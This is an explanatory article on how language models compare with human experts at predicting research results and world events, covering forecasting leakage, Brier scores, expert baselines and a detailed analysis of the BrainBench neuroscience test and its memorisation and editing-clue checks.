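# Language models that out-predict experts: research results, world events and other judgments

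## What does it mean for a language model to out-predict an expert?

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, nearly all of it written by people, adjusting billions of internal numbers so that the tokens that come next in the text get higher probabilities. A model with only this training is called a base model. Developers then tune most models for conversation or reasoning.

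Researchers have compared language models with human experts on tasks where nobody can look up the answer, such as picking the true result of a neuroscience study, estimating the effect of a social experiment, or giving odds on an election. The models now score higher on some of these tasks. How much a higher score means depends on details of the test, especially whether the model could have had access to the answer beforehand and which people it was compared with.

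### Why imitation might stop at the human level

A program that learns to continue human writing also learns human mistakes, so one might expect it to be about as good as the writers it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) state this expectation as a theorem in *Transcendence*. Suppose several experts answer questions, each equally likely to have answered any given one, and a model learns the mixture of their answers perfectly. The model then answers a new question by giving each expert's answer with equal probability, so its expected score is the average of theirs. If three experts are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, the model is right 70% of the time. An average never exceeds its largest member, so at least one expert always does at least as well as the model.

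The proof assumes that the model answers by drawing at random from what it has learned, and that expertise has no bearing on who answers which question. Both assumptions are open to challenge. Zhang and colleagues themselves show that a model can outperform all its experts when the first assumption is dropped, and *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways training data can make this possible.

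Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, also expect a limit, but for a different reason. They argue that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie outside existing human data, so imitation alone "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks". They propose that systems learn by trial and error from the consequences of their own actions. Their argument therefore applies most to base models and less to reasoning models, which developers also train by trial and error.

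The essay *GPTs are predictors not imitators* argues that no such ceiling exists, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. Anyone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by its factors, but predicting the factors from the product requires factoring it. Similarly, a scientist writing a results section only has to report what the experiment found, while a model that gives the finding high probability before reading it has in effect forecast the experiment. A commenter on the essay accepted its conclusion but not its argument. A perfect score would take superhuman ability, the commenter objected, but we can infer little from that about what a model with limited data and computing power will learn. That objection seems right, so we need experiments to find out what models actually learn.

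*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared people and models on the models' own training task, using ordinary web text, and found people consistently worse than even small models of the time, such as GPT-2-large. People did worse both in how often their top guess was right and in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token). But guessing the next word is not a skill that people study or get paid for, whereas predicting how an experiment will come out is much closer to one.

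### Recall, prediction and leakage

Many familiar exams for language models test recall rather than prediction. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a student who remembers a fact about the Gettysburg Address from a history class with a table-tennis fan who predicts who will win the next set, based on knowledge of the players and how they have played so far that day. The fan can be wrong through ignorance or because a breeze catches the ball, and no amount of study removes the second kind of error.

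A forward-looking test uses questions whose answers were not yet known, or not yet published, when the model was trained. Questions with unknown answers are safer, because an unpublished laboratory result may already have circulated as a preprint, while the winner of next year's election is not written down anywhere.

Testers worry about leakage, meaning any route by which the answer reaches the model before it predicts. To guard against it, they usually rely on the training cutoff, the date after which no text entered the model's training data. The cleanest protection is to collect forecasts first and wait for events. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this with a regularly renewed set of questions that have no known answer when the forecasts are submitted. Waiting can take months, so many researchers backtest instead. They choose a past date, try to restrict the model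 to information from before it, and ask questions whose answers are now known.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found several ways for this to fail.

- The selection of questions can give the answer away. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a fair question in 2021. A backtest run in 2025 could include it only if the answer had already come in, and since she would have turned 100 in 2026, that answer had to be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary.
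- Search engines apply date limits badly. A search for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, restricted to the months before the announcement, still returned a page that highlighted the prize.
- Cutoff dates are approximate. GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023, but when a prompt gave the date as November, the model produced the day of a Biden–Xi meeting in the middle of that month. It may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. A few months' margin after the official date would deal with most such cases.

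A model can also have access to human forecasts, which makes comparing it with human forecasters circular, even though the answer itself has not leaked. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, which is close to copying them.

Even a small leak of the answer distorts a model's score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a shift in the forecast towards the truth. Suppose that, without a leak, a model would give a probability of 0.6 to an event that later happens, missing by 0.4. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to certainty raises it to 0.8 and halves the miss to 0.2. Common scoring rules square the miss, so this leak cuts the penalty by three quarters, from 0.16 to 0.04.

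The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, and treats better scores on the older questions as a warning. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of it on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no outcome could have been in the training data. Four of the five still failed. A model has fresher and denser information about the months around its cutoff than about later ones, and this legitimate advantage produces the same pattern of scores as leakage. They prove that forecasts and outcomes alone are not enough to distinguish the two, so an auditor needs other evidence, such as a comparable model with an earlier cutoff. Passing or failing the before-and-after check is therefore only weak evidence of whether a test is sound.

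### How the scores work

The simplest measure is accuracy on two-way choices, such as picking the real abstract from a pair. Guessing gives 50% on average. With 200 pairs, guessing gives between roughly 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, so a score of 55% could easily be luck, while 80% is very unlikely to be.

When forecasters estimate the size of an effect, researchers often report the correlation between predicted and measured effects, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Correlation shows how closely the predictions follow the pattern of the measured effects, but it ignores scale. Someone who predicts effects of 2, 4 and 6 points when the measured effects are 1, 2 and 3 gets a perfect correlation of 1, even though every prediction is double the measured effect.

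Forecasts of events are given as probabilities, and the standard measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If a forecaster gives 0.8 to an event that happens and 0.6 to one that does not, the squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, and the Brier score is (0.04 + 0.36)/2 = 0.20. This is slightly better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 0.5. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, so a forecaster who gave 0.9 to both events would have scored 0.41.

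The Brier score also encourages honest forecasts. If an event has a true chance p and the forecast is f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero when the forecast equals the true chance, and any other forecast makes the expected score worse. The second term depends only on the question. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. A score of 0.05 may therefore reflect great skill on hard questions or no skill on a list of unlikely events, so Brier scores from different sets of questions are a poor basis for ranking forecasters.

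Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often predictions prove right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is useful but a bad measure on its own, as Paleka and colleagues show with an imaginary conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about who will win. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the others. The second forecaster is worse calibrated, because one of the five cardinals given 10% won, a rate of 20%, but is plainly more useful. The second also has the better (lower) Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

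### Which expert?

The meaning of "better than experts" depends on the expert baseline, the human score used for comparison. Suppose three experts give probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 to an event that happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, an average of about 0.117. Their median forecast, 0.7, scores 0.09. A model that gives 0.68 scores about 0.102, which is better than the experts' average score, slightly worse than the score of their median forecast and much worse than the best expert's score.

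Pooling forecasts helps because people err in different directions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives a common justification for using the median, which is that it has no bias if individual errors fall symmetrically around the right value. Karger and colleagues use two medians as baselines, one from 500 members of the public and one from 39 superforecasters, people selected for outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The choice of baseline can change whether a model appears to out-predict people. In October 2025, the best model in ForecastBench's rankings beat the public's median but trailed the superforecasters'. Newer systems have since surpassed that result.

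The best individual expert, who seems the hardest opponent for a model to beat, is usually chosen in hindsight. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) illustrates the problem with AI models in the role of the experts. One of Google's models was the most accurate of three in two of the paper's four studies and the least accurate in the other two, so nobody could have known beforehand which model to trust. When many people compete, luck also raises the winner's score. A fair contest with the best expert would name that expert before the questions resolve.

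The result also depends on how testers summarise the human scores. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) compared OpenAI's o3 model with ten forecasters whom the forecasting site Metaculus had hired for their track records. o3's Brier score was 0.135, while the experts' mean was 0.157 and their median 0.0225. Lu concludes from the median that the experts were far ahead, but o3 leads on the mean. A few confident mistakes can raise the mean Brier score far above the median. For example, three good forecasts that score 0.01 each and one confident mistake that scores 0.81 have a median of 0.01 and a mean of 0.21. Since o3's score is an average over questions, the experts' mean seems the fairer comparison. It is still a rough one, because the experts answered only 157 of the 334 questions.

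Neuroscience is a wide field, and someone who studies memory in people may know little about ion channels in mice. On BrainBench, the neuroscience test from Luo and colleagues, experts averaged 63.4% and the models averaged 81.4%. Expert accuracy rose to 66.2% when counting only the fifth of answers with the highest self-rated expertise on the item. Narrower expertise closed little of the gap on this test, although a high self-rating is weaker evidence of expertise than having run similar experiments.

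An expert's performance also depends on how much time they have and what they can look up. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, therefore asks developers to state how they recruited participants, how much time they allowed, how much of it participants used, and whether participants had internet access. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the models. This is fair in one sense, but much of an expert's skill lies in knowing what to read and whom to ask, and identical conditions can prevent them from using that skill. The paper also proposes sampling adults with at least a secondary education, which is a reasonable baseline for general human ability but not for a claim about experts.

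### Two readings of a win

Suppose a model beats a strong baseline on a test with no leakage. There are two broad accounts of how it did so.

On one account, the model has learned latent structure, meaning the unstated regularities that generate the observations in a domain and support predictions about cases unlike those seen. For a drug study, the model might have learned something that corresponds to how the drug acts on a circuit and what the circuit does. On the other account, pattern aggregation, the model combines many statistical associations found in text (certain methods tend to go with certain findings, certain kinds of bill tend to die in committee) without representing what produces them.

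For example, Newton's law of gravitation predicts both the orbits of the planets and the path of a cannonball. A curve fitted closely to the known orbits may predict those orbits just as well but be no use for predicting the cannonball's path. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that resembles the fitted curve. It was trained on orbits rather than human text and predicted trajectories accurately, but the forces it gave followed a nonsensical law.

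The two accounts predict the same high scores on familiar cases but different scores on unfamiliar ones. A model that has learned latent structure should stay mostly accurate in a new setting if the same causes are at work. A model that aggregates patterns should become less accurate as cases grow less like its training text, and should do worse than chance when the usual association and the real cause imply opposite answers. Questions of that last kind are the most informative. A single model might fit both accounts if it has learned the structure of one field and only the common patterns of another.

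## How did language models outscore neuroscientists on new results?

With BrainBench, a neuroscience test, Luo and colleagues raised the question of whether language models can predict research results better than researchers can. They released a preprint in March 2024, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study online that November.

The idea is that predicting an experiment's result well would require combining findings from thousands of earlier papers. Many of those papers are noisy, some do not replicate, and their subjects range from molecules to behaviour. No neuroscientist can read them all, but a model can train on a large share of them. Models also tend to blend what they have read, which is why they sometimes invent citations. Luo and colleagues argue that this fault is useful when the answer does not exist yet, because a blend of many related findings may be the best available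 guess.

### Writing false results

Each BrainBench item pairs an original abstract from a 2023 issue of the *Journal of Neuroscience* with an altered version that has the same background and methods but a different result. Neuroscientists among the co-authors wrote 200 of the altered versions, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote another 100. The items cover five subfields: behaviour and cognition; cells and molecules; systems and circuits; the neurobiology of disease; and development, plasticity and repair.

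The writers had to make the main finding false while keeping the abstract coherent, with as few edits as possible. For example, they could swap the roles of two brain regions or change "decreases" to "increases". If an abstract reports that one region increases activity in another and later mentions "this increase", changing only the first word would give the answer away, so the writer had to change both. GPT-4 was also told to avoid changes that might be true anyway. For example, a brain-imaging study of learning might mention only the hippocampus even though the striatum was also active, so replacing "hippocampus" with "striatum" would not make the abstract false.

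GPT-4 needed a lot of guidance, so its prompt listed mistakes from earlier attempts, such as editing the opening sentence, contradicting the conclusion or changing a minor finding. Human experts and GPT-4 then checked both the human-made items and GPT-4's. Eight of GPT-4's 100 items matched a human-made version word for word, so there is sometimes one obvious way to reverse a finding.

Luo and colleagues tested 15 models from four families. Llama 2, Galactica and Falcon have training cutoffs between July and December 2022, before the journal published any of the abstracts. The cutoff for Mistral, the fourth family, is unknown. The training data could still have included preprints, but several checks found no sign of memorised text.

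### The experts' task

The team recruited 202 neuroscientists through social media and an email newsletter. It excluded 31 for failing the attention checks, never giving a rating or admitting to cheating. The remaining 171 averaged 10.1 years of experience in neuroscience. They included 43 faculty or academic staff, 43 postdoctoral researchers and 12 research scientists, but also 69 doctoral and predoctoral students, about 40% of the total.

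Each expert judged nine test pairs, six made by people and three by GPT-4. The competing passages appeared in blue and green, and one click chose all the passages of one colour. The experts then rated their confidence and their expertise on sliders from 1 to 100, and said whether they had come across the study before. Luo and colleagues discarded answers on studies the expert recognised and answers given in under five seconds. This left 1,011 judgements on the 200 human-made pairs, about five per pair.

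### How a model chooses

Nobody asked the models which abstract was real. The researchers gave a model each version separately, after a short prompt that cast it as a neuroscientist, and measured the perplexity of the text. For an abstract X made up of t tokens, the formula is

PPL(X) = exp[ −(1/t) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to token i given all the tokens before it. The quantity −ln p is the token's surprise, measured in nats. It is 0 for a token with probability 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. Perplexity is therefore the exponential of the average surprise. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice.

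Suppose a single word carries the result in a 100-token abstract, and the other 99 tokens have an average surprise of 2.0 nats, or 198 in total. If the model gives the true word a probability of 0.30, that word adds 1.20 nats, so the average is 1.992 and the perplexity is 7.33. If it gives the opposite word a probability of 0.10, that word adds 2.30 nats, so the average is 2.003 and the perplexity is 7.41. The model gives the true word three times the probability of the false one, but the perplexities, which determine its answer, differ by only about 1% because the other 99 tokens are the same in both versions.

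In practice, the changed word also shifts the probabilities of later tokens, because the model predicts each token from the text before it. Suppose the true result is the surprising one, so the model gives the original word a probability of 0.10 and the original abstract starts 1.10 nats behind. If 25 later tokens are each 5% more probable after the true word than after the false one, the original gains 25 × ln 1.05 = 1.22 nats and finishes 0.12 nats ahead. Luo and colleagues found reversals like this when they tracked the scores token by token. Of the abstracts the model got wrong at the first altered token, it got 20% right by the end. In one example, the model
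 favored the original at first, switched to the altered version about halfway through, and switched back at the last altered passage.

When both versions have the same number of tokens, the rule picks the one with the higher total probability, but when the lengths differ, averaging can make it pick the less probable one. Suppose the false word in the first example takes two tokens, with the first given a probability of 0.10 and the second almost certain. The same total surprise is then spread over 101 tokens, and the perplexity drops to 7.27. The rule would pick the false version, although the model gives it only a third of the true version's probability. Either version can be the longer one, so this probably adds noise to the scores without favouring one side.

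### The scores

All 15 models did better than the experts' average. These are the accuracies on the human-made pairs, including some extra models that the team tested later:

| Who or what answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| All experts | 63.4% |
| Experts, top fifth of answers by self-rated expertise | 66.2% |
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) | 70.5% |
| Average of the 15 main models | 81.4% |
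| Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) | 82.5% |
| Mistral-7B (7 billion parameters) | 83% |
| BrainGPT (Mistral-7B with extra training) | 86% |

Guessing alone would score 50%, so the raw percentages understate the difference. The models' score of 81.4% is about what someone would get by knowing 63% of the answers and guessing the rest, while the experts' score corresponds to knowing 27%.

Luo and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 20 points for the gap. That seems too narrow, because their test treats the experts' average as exact and the 15 models as independent. A range of roughly 12 to 24 points, which allows for chance in the experts' answers and in the selection of the 200 test abstracts, is more realistic. The lead is still much too large to be luck. It also held in all five subfields, for each model separately, so it does not come from a single subfield that happens to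 suit the models.

Models with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, did about as well as models with up to 180 billion. Accuracy usually fell below 7 billion. TinyLlama scored well below the 7-billion models, though still above the experts. Phi-3 was an exception, which Luo and colleagues attribute to its carefully selected training data. However, Microsoft released Phi-3 in April 2024, after all the abstracts had appeared, so its score is weaker evidence of prediction. Luo, Sun and Love (2024) report in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* that even a 124-million-parameter model matched the experts after training only on neuroscience text.

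Six of the 15 models were tuned for chat or for following instructions, and they scored about 2 to 4 points lower than their base models. Luo and colleagues suspect that tuning for conversation hinders scientific inference. Alternatively, it may only make perplexity a worse measure of what a model knows. A base model is trained only to give accurate probabilities to text like journal abstracts, while tuning changes those probabilities for a different purpose. A chat model could therefore know as much about neuroscience as its base model and still do worse when scored by perplexity. Comparing the stated answers of both kinds of model would help to separate these explanations.

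The models also outscored the neuroscientists on the 100 pairs written by GPT-4, but by a smaller margin. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) chose those pairs for their study of human-machine teams, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, because the gap was smaller. It is unclear why the gap was smaller, but GPT-4 may have left more logical slips that a careful reader can catch without knowing the answer.

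### Confidence

Predictions are more useful if we know which ones to trust. The experts rated their own confidence, and Luo and colleagues measured each model's confidence by the size of the difference in perplexity between the two versions. They ranked the 200 pairs by this difference, divided them into 20 groups of ten and calculated the accuracy in each group. Accuracy rose with confidence for every model and for the experts.

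The study describes both as well calibrated, but it shows only that larger differences go with more correct answers, which is weaker than calibration in the usual sense. A perplexity difference of 0.08 is not a probability, so we cannot check whether a model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The measure is also crude, so it is somewhat surprising that it works as well as it does. A long abstract can make a strong preference look weak. The three-to-one preference in the earlier example produces a difference of about 1.1% in a 100-token abstract but only 0.4% in a 300-token one.

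The regression in the preprint by Luo and colleagues relates the experts' accuracy to their confidence. Its coefficients are heavily rounded, but they imply that experts were right about half the time when they were least confident, which is no better than guessing, and about three-quarters of the time when they were most confident. Even the experts' most confident answers were therefore probably less accurate than the models' answers were on average.

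This link between confidence and accuracy did not hold for the models in *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of natural science experiments, though it did hold for the experts.

### Different mistakes

How difficult a pair was for the models was only weakly related to how difficult it was for experts, which suggests that the models do not simply work like better-read neuroscientists. Luo and colleagues ranked the pairs by difficulty, using the share of experts who answered correctly and, for each model, how far the perplexity of the false version exceeded that of the true one. The correlation between rankings averaged 0.75 for two models, but only 0.15 for a model and the experts.

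The second figure, 0.15, probably understates the similarity between models and people. The human ranking is very noisy because it rests on only about five judgements per pair, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. The size of this effect depends on how much the pairs really differ in difficulty for experts. If the experts' true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across pairs, a real correlation of about 0.21 would show up as 0.15. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the real correlation would be about 0.35. Both are far below the 0.75 correlation among models, although part of that agreement may come from measuring all the models in the same way. On the GPT-4-made pairs, the correlations were 0.83 among models and 0.27 between models and people.

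So the models seem to rely on somewhat different information from the experts, or to use the same information differently. The models also trained on overlapping text and tend to have trouble with the same abstracts. Because their results are highly correlated, the fifteenth model's win over the experts adds little evidence beyond the first few.

### BrainGPT

Luo and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B further on neuroscience papers and called the result BrainGPT. The text consisted of 332,807 abstracts and 123,085 full articles published in 100 journals between 2002 and 2022. It came to 1.3 billion tokens, and the team set aside a tenth of them for validation.

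They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are tables of numbers. Each matrix W turns an input x into an output Wx. LoRA adds a correction, so the output becomes Wx + BAx, and only the matrices A and B change during training. A W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. The team chose a rank of 256, which means that A has 256 rows and B has 256 columns, so together they hold about 2.1 million numbers, an eighth as many as W. Over the whole model, the additions came to about 629 million numbers, or 8% of the original total. One pass through the training text took about 65 hours of computing on graphics processors, which is within reach of a university laboratory.

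Accuracy rose from 83% for Mistral-7B to 86% for BrainGPT, the tuned version. Luo and colleagues call the improvement significant, but their test compares the perplexity of the correct abstracts before and after tuning. It shows that BrainGPT predicts neuroscience prose better, as expected after training on 1.3 billion tokens of it, but not that it picks the right result more often. On 200 pairs, 3 points is a net gain of six answers. That gain would pass the usual 5% significance test only if tuning had turned no right answers into wrong ones. BrainGPT may well be better than Mistral-7B, but 200 pairs are too few to be confident of it.

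Bradley Love, the study's senior author, gives an example in The Transmitter's *How neuroscientists are using AI*. Michael Schwarzschild, a neurologist at Harvard, found a possible biomarker for Parkinson's disease and only later learned that studies from the 1980s and 1990s had contained hints of it. When Love's team tested its models on the finding, the models rated the true result as the most likely. A model should do well in a case like this, where a specialist had missed relevant clues in old papers. But it is a single case, and the team knew the answer when it ran the test.

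### Was the comparison fair?

The test put the experts at a disadvantage because the software drew each expert's pairs from the whole of neuroscience. Counting only the most expert fifth of answers does not fully correct for this, because that group includes expertise ratings as low as about 50 out of 100, lower than we would expect from someone judging work in their own specialty. The group also contains only about 200 answers, so its 66.2% score could easily be off by 6 points in either direction. We therefore do not know how well real specialists would do. To match the models, they would have to score about 18 points above the general average.

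The experts were also unpaid, so their only incentives were curiosity and pride. They were not allowed outside help, and the team excluded anyone who admitted to using it. This rule was hard to avoid because the abstracts, though new to most of the models, were already in print, and an expert with a search engine could have found the paper. Testing experts with their normal tools would require unpublished results.

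Each expert also answered alone. If every judgement had an independent 63.4% chance of being right, a majority vote of five experts would be right about 74% of the time, which is still below the models' score. Real experts share training and assumptions, so the true figure is probably lower. A larger panel might match the models, but only if its members made different mistakes.

The format favoured people in one respect. They saw both versions together, with the differences in colour, so they could concentrate on the point in dispute. A model read each version separately, with no sign that another version existed or that any word might be wrong.

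The bigger difference is that people had to state an answer, while the researchers derived each model's answer from its probabilities. Luo and colleagues defend this choice by citing earlier research in which models gave less reliable judgements when asked in words. That is a good reason to use perplexity to measure what information a model contains, but the 81.4% figure does not describe what a scientist would have got by typing the questions into a chatbot. The method also limited the study to models whose probabilities researchers could access, which excluded the strongest commercial systems of the time.

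The format also made the task easier for everyone, because each pair included the correct result and the test-taker only had to recognize it. I would overrate the models if I ignored this.

 A working scientist has to think of the possible outcomes before weighing them, and BrainBench does not test that step.

### Other fields and reasoning models

Love told Times Higher Education, in *AI better at predicting scientific results than humans*, that the approach "should successfully apply across all of science". The paper suggests, however, that fields built on logical deduction, such as mathematics, might benefit less. Researchers have since tried related tests on other kinds of experiment, for example in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026).

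Love also concluded, in Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*, that a great deal of science is "not truly novel". BrainBench gives this some support, since patterns in older papers were evidently enough to pick the right result most of the time. But even when a model can correctly choose between an increase and a decrease, the study may still be new in other ways, such as its method, the size of its effect or the question it asks.

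The 15 models are now several generations old, and none of them reasoned at length before answering. Luo and colleagues doubted that reasoning would help, because they suspected that prediction in neuroscience depends on many weak, interrelated signals from different subfields, which are hard to put into a chain of steps. They argued that working step by step should improve accuracy if predicting a result were like a deduction.

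No one seems to have published a rerun of BrainBench with reasoning models. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, lists the test among its neuroscience benchmarks, and *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) reuses it but still scores models by perplexity. Perplexity is a poor way to score reasoning models, because their advantage comes from the text they write before answering. A rerun would have to score stated answers instead, and it would need new abstracts because those from 2023 are probably in the training data of current models.

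The closest evidence comes from forecasts of which AI research ideas will succeed. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), reasoning raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3 by about 5 points. GPT-5 also improved when it had more room to reason, but each increase helped less. Llama 3.1, which had no special training in reasoning, lost nearly 3 points when the prompt told it to reason first. Reasoning can help with at least one kind of research forecast, if a model has been trained to do it. No one has tested whether it would help with neuroscience, where the signals may be harder to put into words.

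## What information produced the neuroscience scores?

A model could pick the real abstract on BrainBench without knowing much about the brain. It might have read the abstract during training, or the editing might have left traces in the false version. It might also have learned what neuroscientists tend to publish, which may differ from what is true. Luo and colleagues tested for memorization and, less conclusively, for editing clues. BrainBench cannot test for knowledge of publishing habits, because the published abstract always counts as the right answer.

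### Memory

Training on a passage makes its exact wording less surprising to a model, so a model that had trained on a test abstract would tend to give the real version a lower perplexity. But low perplexity alone does not prove that a model has seen a text. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) points out that simple, predictable passages also get low perplexity, and that a test based on perplexity alone wrongly flags many of them as training data.

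Luo and colleagues therefore compared perplexity with the output of zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. Zlib shortens a file mainly by finding repeated strings in it, and it contains no information about particular speeches or papers. For a passage X, the measure is

ratio = ZLIB(X) / PPL(X)

where ZLIB(X) is the size of the compressed passage in bits and PPL(X) is the model's perplexity. A high ratio means that the passage is hard to compress but easy for the model, which suggests memory. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) used the same comparison, with the fraction the other way up, to look for text that GPT-2 had memorised.

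Suppose three passages are equally long. One repeats a slogan, compresses to 800 bits and has a perplexity of 2, so its ratio of compressed size to perplexity is 400. An ordinary abstract compresses to 6,000 bits and has a perplexity of 8, which gives 750. A famous speech compresses to 6,500 bits, but it appeared so often in the training data that its perplexity is only 1.3, which gives 5,000. Perplexity alone would make the slogan look almost as likely to have been memorized as the speech, but the speech's ratio is far higher.

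Luo and colleagues used the Gettysburg Address as their example of a memorised text. Its old-fashioned English is hard to compress, and it probably appears many times in any large collection of web pages. In the three largest models, the speech's ratio showed signs of memorisation, but the ratios for the BrainBench abstracts did not.

The team also calculated the ratio for biology preprints from two periods. Galactica, a model built for science, trained on preprints from the second half of 2021 but could not have trained on those from the second half of 2023. The ratios for the two periods overlapped heavily. Luo and colleagues suspect that a model stores a paper it has seen once as part of a general pattern, much as people form schemas, and not as a particular text. They may be right, but the overlap also means that the ratio does not reliably distinguish papers Galactica trained on from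 papers it never saw. A normal ratio for the BrainBench abstracts is therefore good evidence that they did not appear many times in the training data, but weak evidence that they never appeared.

Slight memorization could still determine which version the model chooses. In the earlier 100-token example, the true and false versions differed in perplexity by about 1%. If one exposure during training made the true result word slightly more probable and lowered the abstract's perplexity by 1%, that would be enough for the model to choose the true version in a close pair. The zlib ratio would also change by only about 1%, far too little to stand out among the normal differences between abstracts.

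Detecting whether a model was trained on a particular text is generally hard. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models see each training text only once or a few times, so individual texts leave little trace. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) still describes the task as difficult.

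Luo and colleagues also used publication dates to check whether preprints had leaked into the training data. A paper from a January 2023 issue could easily have appeared as a preprint in mid-2022, before the training cutoffs of Llama 2 and Falcon. The preprint of an October paper would more often have come too late. If preprints had leaked, the models should have done better on the early papers, but Luo and colleagues found no such trend. The correlation between an abstract's publication date and a model's margin in favour of the true version was 0.00 for Falcon-180B, −0.03 for Llama-2-70B and 0.03 for Galactica-120B. With only 200 items, the check could easily miss a real correlation of 0.1. It makes large-scale leakage from preprints unlikely but cannot rule out a few leaked items.

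### Training a model from scratch

Researchers can avoid most of this uncertainty by choosing the training text themselves. Luo, Sun and Love did this with GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. They kept its design but trained it from scratch on the neuroscience papers the team had also used for BrainGPT. The collection excludes preprints and all the BrainBench abstracts, and it is about 0.065% the size of Llama 2's training data.

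The version with 124 million parameters scored 63%, almost the same as the experts' 63.4%. The version with 774 million parameters scored 72%. The published BrainBench article calls the performance of a small model trained this way "superhuman", which fits only the larger version. On 200 items, chance could move a score of 72% by about 6 points in either direction, so the larger model's lead is probably real.

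This is much stronger evidence than the zlib ratio, because it does not depend on detecting faint traces of memory. A model can beat the average expert without having seen the answers. The 15 main models scored an average of 18 points above the experts, and the GPT-2 result reproduces 8.6 of those points, a little under half. The rest probably comes from more parameters and more training data, since accuracy was still rising with size among the GPT-2 models. But the GPT-2 experiment cannot rule out that the main models had seen some of the answers and that this helped them.

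Training on neuroscience papers was enough to produce the scores, without web pages, novels, computer code or any training in conversation or reasoning. The smallest model's success also depended on its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-2's standard tokenizer, built from web text, often breaks technical terms into fragments, and a model trained from scratch with it did worse. The tokenizer that Luo, Sun and Love built from the neuroscience papers kept more names of brain regions and neurotransmitters whole. GPT-4 classified 25.4% of the new tokenizer's vocabulary as associated with neuroscience, compared with 12.0% of the standard one's.

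Training on general text can make up for a poor tokenizer. The team trained OpenAI's original GPT-2 further on the neuroscience papers, keeping its standard tokenizer, and it scored 63.5%. Leakage is very unlikely here too, because OpenAI finished training GPT-2 about four years before the journal published the abstracts.

### Editing clues

Even a model with no memory of the abstracts could have benefited from how the team made the false ones. An edited sentence may read slightly oddly, and perplexity is sensitive to odd wording.

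The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel raised a version of this objection soon after the preprint appeared, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Lit mag Guernica implodes, LLMs beat neuroscientists, CS vs. Philosophy deathmatch*. He suggested that language models might be good at noticing the changes GPT-4 makes, and wanted the result repeated with false abstracts written by people. Luo and colleagues do not seem to have replied directly, but people had already written the false versions of their study's 200 main items. Yáñez and colleagues noted that the models' lead was larger on those items than on GPT-4's. If the models had depended on recognising GPT-4's style, their lead should have been larger on GPT-4's items.

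The scoring rule makes Hoel's version of the objection even less likely. Language models usually assign higher probability to machine-written text than to human writing, so GPT-4's style would tend to push them towards the false version. This could be one reason their lead was smaller on those items.

But people leave traces when they edit, too. To find out whether the models relied on the altered wording alone, Luo and colleagues gave them only the sentences containing altered results, in both the original and altered versions. When an abstract had several such sentences, they averaged the accuracy. The models did much worse, and the small GPT-2 models trained from scratch also did worse. If clumsy phrasing in those sentences had been the main clue, accuracy should have stayed about the same, because the phrasing was still there. The models must have used information from elsewhere in the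 abstract.

The team tested whether that information was only general topic and style, which any text about, say, neural circuits might establish. It randomly swapped sentences between abstracts from the same subfield, in both the true and the false versions, so that the results no longer belonged with the study around them. Accuracy was highest with the proper context, lower with the swapped context and lowest with no context, so text from the same subfield helped, but less than text from the same study.

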